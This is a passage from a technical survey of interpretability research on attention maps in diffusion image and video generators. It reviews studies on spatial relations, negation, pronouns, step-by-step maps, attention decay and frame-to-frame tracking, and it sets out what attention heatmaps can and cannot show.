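Cross-attention also has no information about word order except what the token vectors contain, because it adds up weighted value vectors and a sum is the same in any order. If every word had a fixed vector, the two prompts would be identical to the model. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) tested this in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* with small models trained on prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". One model received a fixed random vector for each word, with no information about the word's position. It drew the right shapes in 85.9% of pictures and the right colours in 89.9%, but it put the right colours on the right shapes in only 41.5%. The arrangement was correct in 20.7%, half of that number, as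 would be expected if the model chose at random which object went on top. When the vectors also encoded each word's position, the last two figures rose to 85.5% and 84.3%.

The maps also don't show why the cat is on the left. Neither prompt about the cat and the dog mentions left or right, so the seed, the verb or the model's training could have put it there.

### Number and negation

The number of patches in the map for "cats" depends on the threshold, so it may not match the number of cats in an image generated from "three cats". Suppose DAAM's totals across a row of five positions are 60, 20, 60, 30 and 60, because the second and third cats sit close together. At τ = 0.4 the cut-off is 24 and the mask has two patches. At τ = 0.6 the cut-off is 36 and the mask has three.

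Even a perfect mask would not explain a counting error. If the prompt specifies three cats and the model draws four, an accurate map for "cats" covers all four, and the map for "three" may well do the same. Neither map shows that there should be three cats or how the model came to draw a fourth.

Negation is even harder to see in an attention map because attention weights are never negative. In "a street with no cars", the word "no" has to work some other way, such as by changing the vector for "cars" in the text encoder. The value vector for "cars" could then push the latent away from cars, and a bright patch on the road would mark where attention was suppressing them. If the negation fails and cars appear, the map for "cars" covers them, just as it would for "a street with cars".

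### The sour cream that the model had ruled out

*UReason* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure of this kind. The benchmark tested eight open models that write out their reasoning before they generate an image, using 2,000 prompts that describe their targets indirectly. In one prompt, a street vendor is about to put sour cream on a beef taco when the customer shouts "No dairy!" One model, Bagel, correctly reasoned that the taco should have no sour cream. It ended its reasoning with a refined prompt that described only the shell, the beef and the lettuce, but the image it generated still had sour cream.

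Following DAAM, the researchers drew a map for the word "cream" in the reasoning, and it was bright over the cream in the picture. They also selected the region with the cream and ranked all the text tokens by how strongly the region attended to them. The "cream" from the reasoning was among the top ten, excluding special tokens. The map correctly shows where the cream is, but it would look much the same if the customer had asked for extra cream. It contains no trace of the decision to leave the cream out, so it can't show where that decision was lost.

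Yang and colleagues conclude that a word can influence the picture just by being in the text. The map is weak evidence for this, since the region may attend to "cream" only because it already looks like cream. A controlled experiment with Bagel gives better evidence about the influence of the reasoning by keeping the refined prompt fixed and varying the text before it.

| Text given to the image generator | Correct images |
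|---|---|
| Refined prompt alone | 62.6% |
| Refined prompt, repeated eight times | 56.6% |
| Original reasoning, then refined prompt | 21.0% |
| Reasoning from an unrelated prompt, then refined prompt | 16.4% |

The reasoning clearly does harm, and its length alone explains little of it. Unrelated reasoning, which would rarely mention the object to leave out, did even more harm than the original, so words for excluded objects can't account for most of the drop. The word "cream" may still have caused the cream on this taco. One could test this by replacing "sour cream" in the reasoning with another topping, keeping the seed, and seeing what appears.

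Yang and colleagues show two more cases like this. In one, a rabbit eats a carrot and a farmer plants a radish in its place, but the picture still has the carrot, and the map for "orange" covers it. In the other, code sets a variable for sunglasses to false, but the driver in the picture wears them. Bagel's reasoning was right both times. The three cases are illustrations, and Yang and colleagues do not count how often maps behave this way.

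The benchmark also includes counting errors. One refined prompt asked for two green apples on a table and one in a bowl, and Bagel drew three on the table and one in the bowl. An accurate map for "apple" would cover all four. In the study's analysis, 75.4% of Bagel's errors were failures to draw what the model had correctly worked out, including counts, positions, attributes and lettering. Finding such an error requires comparing the picture with the prompt, which a person can do without a map.

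### Testing pronouns with DAAM

The link between a pronoun and the noun it refers to is also a relation. In *Picturing Ambiguity*, Park, Janecek and colleagues (2024) tried to identify this link from attention maps. Their dataset, WinoVis, has 500 prompts such as "The ant could not carry the leaf because it was too weak". A person understands that "it" is the ant. The researchers generated images with four versions of Stable Diffusion and made DAAM maps for the pronoun and the two nouns. If the pronoun's map overlapped the map for "ant", they took this to mean that the model had understood "it" as the ant.

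They turned each map into a mask by keeping its brightest 10% of pixels. They discarded images in which words from the prompt appeared as writing, because the maps then tend to highlight the writing. They also discarded images in which the masks for the two nouns had an IoU above 0.4. In the remaining images, they assigned the pronoun to the noun whose mask overlapped the pronoun's mask with an IoU above 0.4, choosing the noun with the higher IoU if both qualified. If neither did, they recorded "neither".

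| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.5 | Version 2.0 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded, writing in the image | 178 | 135 | 160 | 2 |
| Discarded, nouns overlap | 24 | 36 | 71 | 73 |
| Correct noun | 24 | 38 | 55 | 1 |
| Wrong noun | 24 | 31 | 42 | 0 |
| Neither | 250 | 260 | 172 | 424 |

Version 2.0 did best, with pronoun maps that matched the correct noun in 55 (56.7%) of the 97 images where they matched either noun. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in nine, so the result doesn't show that the model resolves pronouns at all.

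Discarding images in which the two nouns highlight overlapping regions makes sense, because if "ant" and "leaf" highlight the same region, the map for "it" can't show which noun the pronoun refers to. But the scores then cover only images in which the model kept the two objects apart. The researchers also acknowledge that the filter missed some blended objects.

The masks themselves may produce many of the "neither" results. All the masks have the same area, so two of them need to share about 57% of their pixels to reach an IoU of 0.4. If the ant fills a fifth of the picture, a mask can cover only half of the ant. The masks for "ant" and "it" could then cover different halves of the same ant and have an IoU of 0.

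A more basic problem is that Stable Diffusion's text encoder reads from left to right, and in these prompts the words that show what "it" refers to come after "it". The vector for "it" therefore contains nothing from "too weak". Replacing "weak" with "heavy" makes "it" refer to the leaf, but doesn't change the vector for "it". The map for "it" can change only through the later words' effect on the rest of the computation. A model could handle the sentence well by making the ant look feeble, without leaving any sign of this in the map for "it".

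For some prompts, the attention map is the only evidence of how the model understood a pronoun, and nothing in the image can confirm it. In "The thief stole the diamond because it was valuable", the diamond would look the same however the model understood "it". Park and colleagues included such prompts to test how well the models understand purely textual information.

With SDXL, the map for the pronoun often spread across the whole image, although in one example the maps for both nouns were accurate. The researchers suggest that larger models may be harder to interpret and worse at resolving pronouns. The result supports only the first suggestion, because the method produced almost no readable results for SDXL, and a model with unreadable maps may still draw the right scene. The researchers also set both IoU thresholds by inspecting 50 images from version 2.0, so they may not suit SDXL.

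### Layout in self-attention, content in value vectors

Other parts of the network contain more of the composition. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied one of them, the self-attention layers, in *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*. They generated images from prompts that differed only in an animal or a colour, using ten animals and ten colours. They then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to name the animal or colour from an attention map alone. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

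| Word in the prompt | Probe accuracy, word's cross-attention map | Probe accuracy, self-attention map |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 95% | 55% |
| "sheep" | 98% | 44% |
| "white" | 90% | 19% |
| "red" | 76% | 13% |

A classifier can identify a word from its cross-attention maps. The self-attention maps contain little information about colour but some about animals, probably because they include the animals' outlines.

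The researchers then edited images by copying attention maps from an original picture into the generation of a new one. When they copied the cross-attention maps in every layer, a dog did not fully turn into a rabbit and a black car did not turn coral. When they instead copied only the self-attention maps in layers 4 to 14, the edit worked and the picture kept its structure. Copying the self-attention maps in every layer also kept the structure but prevented the edit.

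This intervention is evidence that self-attention holds much of the layout and shape. In Prompt-to-Prompt, copying cross-attention weights also preserved the layout. The two results are compatible because both kinds of layer work on the same latent and either can constrain it. Someone who looks only at the maps for words therefore misses layers that can determine the layout independently of those maps.

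The probes also found some evidence of attribute binding. For prompts of the form "a red car", the probe classified the colour correctly from the map for "car" in about 43% of cases, averaged over the five colours that Liu and colleagues report in detail. With the map for "a", it was correct in about 10% of cases, no better than guessing. This fits a left-to-right encoder, since "a" comes before the colour. A noun's map can therefore contain some information about its adjective, but it took a trained classifier to find it, and a person looking at the heatmap would not see it.

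Self-attention maps would not show who is chasing whom either. They have a weight for every pair of positions, so they can link the cat's region to the dog's, which the map for a single word can't do. But the link is unlabeled, and it could reflect the chase, the animals' similar fur or the grass they both stand on.

The content that moves between words and image depends on the value vectors and on the output matrix that each head applies to them. Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the change that cross-attention makes to the latent as

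$$\Delta z = A(z,c) \cdot c\,W_{OV}$$

Attention maps show only A, the table of attention weights. They don't show the token vectors, c, or W_OV, the value matrix multiplied by the output matrix.

The researchers split each head's W_OV into components with singular value decomposition. Each component responds to one direction in the text vectors and adds one direction to the latent. To find the components for a concept, they compared pairs of prompts such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style" and ranked the components by how much their contribution changed. They then set the top components to zero and generated images.

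The test used prompts that others had written to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce nudity. Removing the top 20% of the nudity components reduced the share of images in which a detector found nudity from 25.0% to 4.2% on one test set, and from 97.9% to 41.1% on a harder one. The edit did not change the matrices that compute the attention weights, so the attention maps are identical with and without the edit until the first edited layer changes the latent.

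The attention weights are related to the content that the layer transmits, although Bae and colleagues describe them as independent of it. The keys and value vectors both come from the same token vectors, and Liu and colleagues could use probes to identify an animal from the weights alone. The experiments on W_OV cover only single concepts, mainly artistic styles, lighting and nudity. Whether "chasing" has its own components, or components that differ for the chaser and the chased, remains untested.

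### A spatial relation traced through a small model

Wang and colleagues go further by tracing how a relation in the prompt reaches the picture. Their images contain two objects on a grey background, with three possible shapes, two colours and eight relations such as "above" and "lower left". They trained diffusion transformers from scratch, the largest with 12 layers of 12 heads. One version was the model already described, with random word vectors and position information. Another used vectors from T5 and did nearly as well, arranging the objects correctly in 80.8% of pictures. Both learned colour first, then shape, then which colour went with which shape, and finally spatial relations.

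To find the heads responsible, the researchers sorted the text tokens into categories, such as relation words and shape words, and the image positions by the object they belonged to. For each pair of categories, they averaged the attention over the denoising steps, which left one number per head. This let them search more than 10 million maps while keeping the heads separate, which DAAM does not do.

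In the version with random vectors, two heads mostly determine which object goes where. The first, in layer 2, links the relation word to the positions where the first object will go. It is active at the first step, when the latent is only noise. For "above", its map is a smooth gradient that is brightest at the top, and the map for "below and right" is the sum of the maps for "below" and "right". The head's output marks those positions. The second head, in layer 4, becomes active later. In this head, the marked positions attend to the word for the first object's shape, such as "square".

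The researchers tested each part of this account by intervening on the heads. Blocking the first head's attention to relation words lowered the share of correct arrangements from 67% to 33%. Blocking the second head's attention to object words lowered shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. Doing the same to other heads had little effect. They also gave the second head an artificial input made of position information and the first head's output. The tagged positions then attended to "square", but no clear pattern appeared when the first head's output was left out.

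In this model, one head's attention map for "above" at the first step does show the relation, by marking where the first object should go. But a DAAM map for "above" would mix this map with those of 143 other heads and all the later steps. The tag that connects "above" to "square" also passes through the value and output matrices, so no attention map shows it directly, and the second head's map shows only its effect.

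The version with T5 does the same task differently. The search found no clear head for relation words, and hiding those words from the image had little effect. But hiding the second shape word lowered the accuracy of shapes, colour matching and arrangement by 50%, because T5 had already mixed the relation into the vector for that word. For the prompt "blue circle is to the lower left of red square", the researchers took the vector for "square", subtracted the part that represented "lower left" and added three times the part for "lower right". The objects moved to match the new relation and kept their shapes and colours.

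The vector for the word "square" determines where both the square and the circle go, and the words "lower left" are hardly necessary for placing the circle at the lower left. A reader could easily miss this, because the map for "lower left" seems the natural place to look for an explanation of the circle's position, and the map for "square" seems to concern only the square.

The T5 version was also fragile. Adding "the" before the second object reduced the share of correct arrangements from 80.8% to 49.8%, though colour matching improved from 82.0% to 89.4%. The model with random vectors performed about the same after the change. A map could still highlight each object accurately when the arrangement was wrong.

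These are small models trained on simple scenes, and real generators may work differently. The researchers also examined PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained image generator, but it produced usable results for only 8 of 30 object pairs. Hiding words suggested that both the relation words and the object words carried spatial information, and a few attention heads seemed to be involved. "Above" is also easier than "chasing", because it corresponds to a fixed direction on the grid.

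### The parts of composition that the maps do carry

The maps are better at showing where things will go, sometimes before those things are visible. Cole and Grierson found that at step 2 of 15 in the video generator Wan, the video still looked like noise, but a word's attention map already showed the layout of the finished scene. They infer that the model fixes much of the composition very early. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that the first head in their model is active before the latent contains any objects.

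Cole and Grierson compared the attention map with the noisy latent, which probably exaggerates how much earlier the map shows the layout. Subtracting the network's noise estimate at any step gives a rough version of the finished video, and that version may show the layout even when the latent does not. It is therefore unclear whether the map showed anything that the rough version did not.

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, made the stricter comparison in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long learned list, and labelled each feature with the objects that tended to appear where it was active. For a prompt about men walking on a dirt path with palm trees behind them, the features from the first step were enough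 to predict where the objects would appear in the final picture, even though the network's estimate of the finished image at that step showed nothing recognisable.

An intervention supports this reading. For "An apple in a basket", the researchers strengthened the apple features in the bottom-right quarter of the latent and removed them everywhere else, and all the apples appeared in that quarter. These features come from the output of whole attention blocks, not from the attention weights. The result shows that the layout exists early in the network. This makes it more believable that Wan's maps pick up the layout, but it doesn't show that they contain all of it.

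An attention map can show where a named thing is and roughly how much space it takes up, and two maps together can show simple spatial relations. If the map for "cat" is centred at column 20 of a 64-column grid and the map for "dog" at column 44, the cat is to the left of the dog. This comparison works whether or not the prompt contained the words "to the left of", so it doesn't show whether those words put the cat there. To find out, one would have to change them to "to the right of", keep the seed and see whether the animals trade places.

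## What the maps do not show about time

A generated video has two kinds of time, the order of the denoising steps and the order of the frames. Wan denoises all the frames together at each step, so a word's attention map at that step is itself a short video. An image generator has only the denoising steps, and the usual map for a word discards their order by adding up the attention from every step.

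### How adding up the steps erases their order

Suppose a model generates "a dog on a beach with an umbrella" in four steps. The invented weights below are for "umbrella" at two latent positions in two runs.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, upper position | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Run A, lower position | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
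| Run B, upper position | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Run B, lower position | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

In run A, attention to "umbrella" starts high and nearly vanishes, while in run B it starts near zero and grows. DAAM sums attention over the steps, so their order doesn't affect its total. Because the two runs have the same average, DAAM would draw the same heatmap for both, with a bright patch at the upper position.

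Averaging can also make one moving patch look like two fixed ones. If a word's attention is on the left for the first half of the steps and on the right for the second half, the averaged map has two patches of medium brightness. Attention on both sides at half the strength throughout would give the same map.

### Early, middle and late maps

As early as 2022, Hertz and colleagues printed maps of "bear" and "bird" from individual steps below the averaged ones. *D-Fusion* (Hu, Zhang and Kuang, 2025) describes how such maps change over 20 steps in Stable Diffusion 2.1, using the prompt "a cat playing chess". In the early steps, the layout has not fully formed, and the maps don't locate the cat or the chess set accurately. In the middle steps, the maps mark the objects precisely. In the late steps, they shift to details such as the cat's face.

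This description covers only one prompt, in an appendix, and includes no measurements. It differs slightly from what Cole and Grierson saw in Wan, where a map at step 2 of 15 already showed the layout. The two observations don't necessarily conflict, because the models are different and step 2 of 15 comes after more denoising than step 2 of 20 would.

If the description holds more widely, an averaged map of "cat" mixes a vague early patch, an outline of the animal and a bright spot on its face. A reader might take the bright spot to mean that the word mainly produced the face, when it may only reflect where attention was concentrated after the rest of the cat was finished.

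In their 15-step runs, Cole and Grierson saw that the last few layers were most active during the first three steps, while attention in the first few layers was brighter during the last three. A map that averages the layers within each step hides this change, even though it keeps the steps in order. They observed the pattern by eye in eight clips and say the role of each layer needs further study.

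### Attention decay

Run A in the table imitates a failure that Agarwal and colleagues call "attention decay". In their example from Stable Diffusion, the maps for "dog", "beach" and "umbrella" all had high weights in the first three steps. By the end, the map for "umbrella" had hardly any weight left, and the picture showed a dog and a beach but no umbrella. They conclude that the model starts with information about all three but fails to retain it.

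Their remedy is the second of the two losses in A-STAR, the one that keeps maps from fading. At each step the method turns a word's map into a mask B of its highly weighted positions. It then compares the word's next map, A, with that mask:

$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \frac{\sum \min(A, B)}{\sum (A + B)}$$

The sums run over all positions, and for several words the method adds their losses. Suppose the mask covers two positions, and the next map has weights of 0.4 and 0.2 there and a total of 0.1 elsewhere. The loss is 1 − 0.6/2.7 = 0.78. Halving all the map's weights raises the loss to 0.87, so changing the latent to lower the loss counteracts the fading.

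The loss also rises if the weight moves. With 0.1 inside the mask and 0.6 outside, the total is unchanged but the loss is 0.96. Hu and colleagues describe a shift from the whole cat to its face, which would therefore count partly as decay even if the total weight stayed the same. Because the method makes a new mask at every step, it penalises a gradual shift less than a sudden one.

Attention to "umbrella" may fade because the umbrella has been lost, rather than the reverse. If the upper part of the picture turns into plain sky for some other reason, its queries will match "umbrella" less and less. High weights in the first steps are also weaker evidence than they seem, since the latent is then almost pure noise. They show only that the noise happened to match the word's key, not that the image was already set to contain an umbrella. The scores for A-STAR's separate losses, given earlier,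 show that preventing the fading helps, so the fading is probably also a cause.

### Reading the maps step by step

Xiao and Legrady built a system that averages each word's attention maps over layers and heads but keeps a separate map for each step. They generated images from 60 prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 30 steps and the same 16 seeds for every prompt. The prompts come in families, such as an object alone, an object with an attribute, an object with a background, and two objects.

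Thirty maps per word are tedious to compare by eye, so the system summarises each one with its entropy, a measure of how widely the attention is spread. It first divides the map by its total, so that the values p(i) at all positions i sum to 1, and then computes

$$H = -\sum_i p(i)\,\log p(i)$$

On a grid of four positions, an attention map with 0.25 at every position has an entropy of 1.39. A map with 0.7 at one position and 0.1 at the other three has an entropy of 0.94. Moving the 0.7 to another position leaves the entropy at 0.94, so entropy cannot show whether the attention has moved.

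The system measures how much the attention map changes from each step to the next in three ways. The L1 change is the sum of the absolute differences at all positions, the L2 distance is the square root of the summed squared differences, and the cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. If a map has weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the 0.7 swaps places with one of the 0.1s, these come to 1.2, 0.85 and 0.69. The system plots entropy and these transition measures as curves along a timeline, and a user can move a slider to any step to see its maps.

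This recovers some of the information that averaging removes. A patch of attention that jumps from left to right has low entropy at every step and one large transition, while a word that attends to both sides throughout has higher entropy and no transition. The system would be worse at detecting attention decay. If every weight for "umbrella" falls to a tenth while the pattern stays the same, the entropy doesn't change and the cosine distance is zero. The L1 and L2 measures would detect the drop in raw weights, but Xiao and Legrady normalise the maps first, which can remove it. Plotting the raw total for each word as well would show the decay.

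The curves mostly followed the expected pattern, with attention spread out and changing a lot in the early steps, then changing little later. This may be partly due to the scheduler, which sets how much noise each step removes, because a step that changes the latent more will usually change the queries more, and therefore the maps. Xiao and Legrady used a single scheduler and don't claim that the pattern holds for others, or for newer models such as SDXL and Flux.

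Xiao and Legrady divide the timeline into four named phases: early exploration, semantic anchoring, relational organization and detail refinement. They chose four phases for the interface, and they say the names are aids to reading, not stages they discovered in the model. In a pilot study, eight people saw a screen with four labelled bands, and most reported four phases for "a bird on a branch". This result shows that people could read the display.

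The median ratings for the timeline, the phase bar and participants' own understanding of the process were all at least 4 out of 5. Participants often said the maps for "bird" and "branch" differed most in the early to middle steps. Xiao and Legrady treat the pilot as a way to improve the design, not as a statistical test, and warn that users may take the displays as proof of cause. Users are arguably more tempted to make that mistake with a timeline than with a single heatmap, because they can see attention to "bird" gather before the bird appears.

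### Changing the prompt partway through

*Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues, 2025) tests when a word can affect the picture by adding it at different steps. Generation starts with a neutral prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person", switches to "a realistic photo of an old person" at a chosen step, and then runs to the end. A vision-language model then checks whether the person in the image is old. Repeating this with 100 seeds gives the insertion's success rate at that step, and repeating it at every step gives a curve of success rate over time.

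They tested about 800 combinations of concept and setting on five models. The table uses their results for accessories, such as glasses, to show how far into the denoising schedule a user can wait before adding the word and still succeed at the stated rate.

| | Succeeds half the time | Succeeds 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 59% of the way | 47% of the way |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 54% of the way | 42% of the way |
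| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 47% of the way | 38% of the way |

Accessories are among the last attributes to settle. For physical traits in Stable Diffusion 3.5, the halfway success rate comes much sooner, 31% of the way through generation. Style, weather, season, time of day and colour have to enter earliest, while age and gender fall between these and accessories. Attributes generally settle earlier in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux than in the older models.

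An attention map shows where a word's attention goes, but not how late in the run the word can be added and still take effect. The word "snowy" could keep a steady share of the attention through all 50 steps, even though adding it after the first part of the run no longer makes the scene snowy. How late a word can be added also depends on the rest of the picture. In SDXL, a baby can be added later at a playground than at a bus stop, and a horse has to be added to a living room earlier than a cat.

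Sammani and colleagues also did the reverse, starting with the concept in the prompt and deleting it partway. Deletion tended to stop working considerably earlier than insertion. They don't use deletion as their main measure because its results were less stable and depended on the pair of prompts, but it is the more informative experiment for interpreting attention maps. If the person still looks old after "old" is deleted, the latent and the other words were enough to preserve the person's age. In a normal run, attention to "old" after that step is therefore not needed to make the person look old, however bright the map is.

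The insertion curves measure when a concept can still be added, which may differ from when the model settles on it in an ordinary run. If a run begins without "old", the model has already started forming a younger person by the time the word is added, and it then has to change that person. The researchers also left out seeds that produced the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. When too few seeds remained, they steered the model away from the concept until the switch, which may make insertion harder. The choice of vision-language model seems to matter little, at least for animals, where four of them gave closely matching curves.

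Knowing when to add a word to the prompt helps with image editing. On 1,760 edited images, Sammani and colleagues added the new word at the step where insertion succeeds half the time. The results stayed closer to the original pictures than those from a version of Prompt-to-Prompt (similarity of 0.889 against 0.867) and matched the new prompt slightly better (0.224 against 0.222). Their method changes only the prompt, whereas Prompt-to-Prompt edits through the attention maps. The comparison is not quite even, since that version of Prompt-to-Prompt was designed for editing real images.

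The same study gives an example of how averaging can mislead. For SDXL, the researchers averaged DAAM-style maps of the inserted word over all 40 steps, and the maps were weaker and less coherent when they inserted the word late. The average includes the steps before the insertion, which presumably add little or nothing because the word isn't in the prompt yet. Suppose the word has a weight of 0.2 at every step after it is inserted. Its average would be 0.15 if it were inserted after 10 steps and 0.05 if it were inserted after 30. The late map would look three times weaker even if the model attended to the word just as strongly once it was there.

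### Late attention that the model can do without

If the words in a prompt influence the image mostly in the early steps, a model should be able to skip cross-attention in later ones. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Faster Diffusion via Temporal Attention Decomposition* to make generation faster. They first generated images from 1,000 COCO captions with Stable Diffusion 2.1 in 25 steps and measured how much the output of the cross-attention layers changed from one step to the next. The changes became small within 5 to 10 steps.

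These outputs are called "cross-attention maps", but their formula includes the value vectors, so a steady output doesn't guarantee steady attention weights. If attention shifts between two tokens with similar value vectors, both tokens' heatmaps change but the output hardly does.

In a further experiment, an empty prompt replaced the real one for part of the run. With the real prompt for the first 10 steps and the empty one for the other 15, the example picture of an astronaut on a horse came out essentially as before. With the order reversed, image quality on COCO fell sharply. The empty prompt also switches off classifier-free guidance, because the two passes that guidance compares become identical, so the harm in the early steps may come partly from losing the guidance.

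Their acceleration method, TGATE, makes a less drastic change. It saves each cross-attention layer's output at a chosen step, averaged over the passes with and without the prompt, and reuses it for the rest of the run. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from a set of real ones, so lower is better.

| | Normal run, 25 steps | Output frozen after step 10 | Output frozen after step 5 |
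|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 23.9 | 23.3 | 20.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 22.6 | 21.3 | 19.9 |
| SDXL | 24.6 | 23.4 | 22.7 |

Freezing the output did not worsen results by this measure, and the step-10 setting cut the time to generate an SDXL image from 53 to 34 seconds. PixArt-Alpha, a diffusion transformer, needed cross-attention for more steps. On a different set of images, its FID rose from 9.7 to 11.3 when the output was frozen after step 10, but stayed about the same when it was frozen after step 15.

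FID doesn't measure how well an image matches its prompt. Liu and colleagues report a slight decline in that match, and had the impression that the images tend towards simpler patterns and objects. Late cross-attention therefore still has some effect, probably on details, which would fit the late maps of the cat's face.

This is consistent with the insertion experiments, in which new glasses could appear more than halfway through generation. A new word abruptly changes the output of cross-attention, whereas an old word has already had its effect. Late cross-attention can evidently still change the picture if the prompt changes, but otherwise it has little effect.

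DAAM gives every step the same weight, so in a 25-step run, 15 of the 25 maps it combines come from after step 10, when the model can mostly run on a frozen cross-attention output. Those later maps help locate objects because the latent by then resembles the finished picture, and Tang and colleagues found that every step seemed to improve their segmentation score. The early maps are more relevant for showing which words shaped the picture, but they are also the blurriest. Choosing the steps with the clearest maps therefore tends to select those where the word matters least.

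Liu and colleagues report the opposite pattern for self-attention, which seems less important early and crucial later. They could not remove it without ruining the image, so they reused its output for several steps at a time. Doing this early in the run reduced quality only slightly. This shows that early outputs can be a few steps out of date without much harm, but it does not establish that early self-attention is unimportant.

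### A map that follows a car

In a video, each step's map also varies from frame to frame, so the frames need to be kept separate as well as the steps. For "a red car driving fast through the rocky mountains", Cole and Grierson found that the map for "car" followed the car across the picture, showing where it was at each moment. Averaging over frames would turn this into a streak along the road, which would not show which way the car was going.

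The map stayed on the car, but its brightness rose and fell as the video played. Cole and Grierson saw this pulsing in many of their videos. They suggest it may come from the way Wan compresses time, from their method of extracting the maps, or from something in the attention itself, but they did not test these explanations.

Some possible causes of the pulse are easy to tell apart. Wan compresses a clip of 41 frames into 11 latent frames, so the map has only 11 moments, which the tool stretches to fit the video. If the 11 raw values at the car already rise and fall, the stretching didn't cause the pulse. If the weights of all the ordinary words pulse together, the special tokens are probably taking a larger share in some frames than in others. If the pulse keeps the same rhythm in clips of different things, it more likely comes from how the model handles time than from the car.

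Without such checks, we can't conclude that the word "car" had less influence on a dim frame. The car is just as visible in the dim frames as in the bright ones, and self-attention could be supplying its appearance from neighbouring frames.

An attention map can follow an object without explaining its motion. If two identical red cars pass each other, the map for "car" shows two bright patches that merge and then separate. It would look the same if the cars met, stopped and reversed, because the map shows where there is a car in each frame but not which car is which from one frame to the next.

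### Motion and the attention between frames

Frames in Wan's transformer exchange information only in self-attention, where a position in one frame can attend to any position in another. In cross-attention, each latent position attends only to the prompt's tokens, so shuffling the frames just before a cross-attention layer and restoring their order just after would not change the result. The information that keeps the car consistent as it moves must therefore pass through the self-attention layers.

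In *Emergent Temporal Correspondences from Video Diffusion Transformers*, Nam, Son and colleagues (2025) measured attention between frames, mainly in CogVideoX-2B, a model that applies attention jointly to the text and all the frames. Their method, DiffTrack, compares the query of a point in the first frame with the keys of every position in a later frame. It takes the best match as the point's new position, and repeating this for each frame gives a track.

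The researchers generated 50 videos of moving objects and 50 of still scenes with a moving camera, and compared the tracks with those from CoTracker, a separate tracking program. They scored every layer at every step on whether the match was correct, how much attention the best match received, and how much attention went to other frames in total. They combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.25, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.63. A layer that matches points correctly but barely attends to other frames therefore gets a low score, which is appropriate because its matches can have little effect on the video.

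CogVideoX-2B has 30 layers and used 50 steps, which makes 1,500 layer-step combinations. The 20 combinations with the best matches all came from the same layer. Averaging over all the layers would obscure that layer's matches by mixing them with weaker ones from the other 29.

Matching queries with keys also gave better tracks than comparing the layers' outputs. With ConceptAttention, by contrast, the layers' outputs located objects better than raw attention weights did. Nam and colleagues suggest that value vectors contain information about appearance, which dilutes the geometric information. That would explain both results, because appearance helps to recognise a dog but not to tell one patch of its fur from another.

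The matches improved over most of the denoising steps and got slightly worse at the end. Nam and colleagues think the early steps rely on the text and on attention within each frame to set up the scene, and later steps determine the motion. This fits the finding that cross-attention matters early and self-attention later. But points are hard to match in a latent that is mostly noise, so the low early scores don't show that the motion is still undetermined. Switching the prompt from "driving" to "parked" at different steps, as Sammani and colleagues did for images, would better show when the motion is determined.

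An experiment by Nam and colleagues gives evidence that these layers help produce motion. They disturbed the attention between frames in the best-matching layers, which makes the video worse, and then steered generation away from that worse version. They report that motion became more consistent, according to both human raters and automatic measures.

Maps of attention between frames can mislead too. *TrackCraft3R* (2026) describes a point tracker made from a video diffusion transformer. Some of its layers mostly attend to the same place in the picture, whatever is there, while a smaller set matches the same physical point as it moves, such as a spot on a flying baseball. The same layers matched points in different videos. If the object hardly moves, the two kinds of layer give nearly the same map, so telling them apart requires a moving object.

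Storing all these weights for a Wan video is impractical, but a study of a few chosen points in one or two layers needs only a small fraction of them. The result is a track that links the car's positions across frames, which the map for "car" does not do. With two identical cars, the track can show which is which after they pass each other. But it isn't tied to any word, so it can't show whether the car is moving because of "driving", because of "fast", or because cars on mountain roads usually move in the training videos.

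## Testing whether a map explains the image

In 2019, language model researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's output. Some of their arguments apply directly to heatmaps from image generators, but others are weaker there because a generator works differently.

### The dispute over language models

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models that take a text and give a short answer, such as whether a film review is positive. Most of their results come from BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that process a text in both directions, so each word's vector also contains information about the surrounding words. A single attention layer weights the word vectors and adds them up, and a final layer predicts the answer from the sum.

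Researchers reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

To check the agreement, they used two measures of importance. The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. Kendall's tau compares two rankings and is 1 if they have the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The table gives the average tau between attention and importance for some of the tasks, using the first class where a task has two.

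| Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, no mixing between words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Anemia type in hospital records | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

In the BiLSTMs, attention agreed only weakly with either measure. The two measures agreed with each other more than with attention, by 0.2 or more on average, so the low figures don't simply mean that importance can't be measured.

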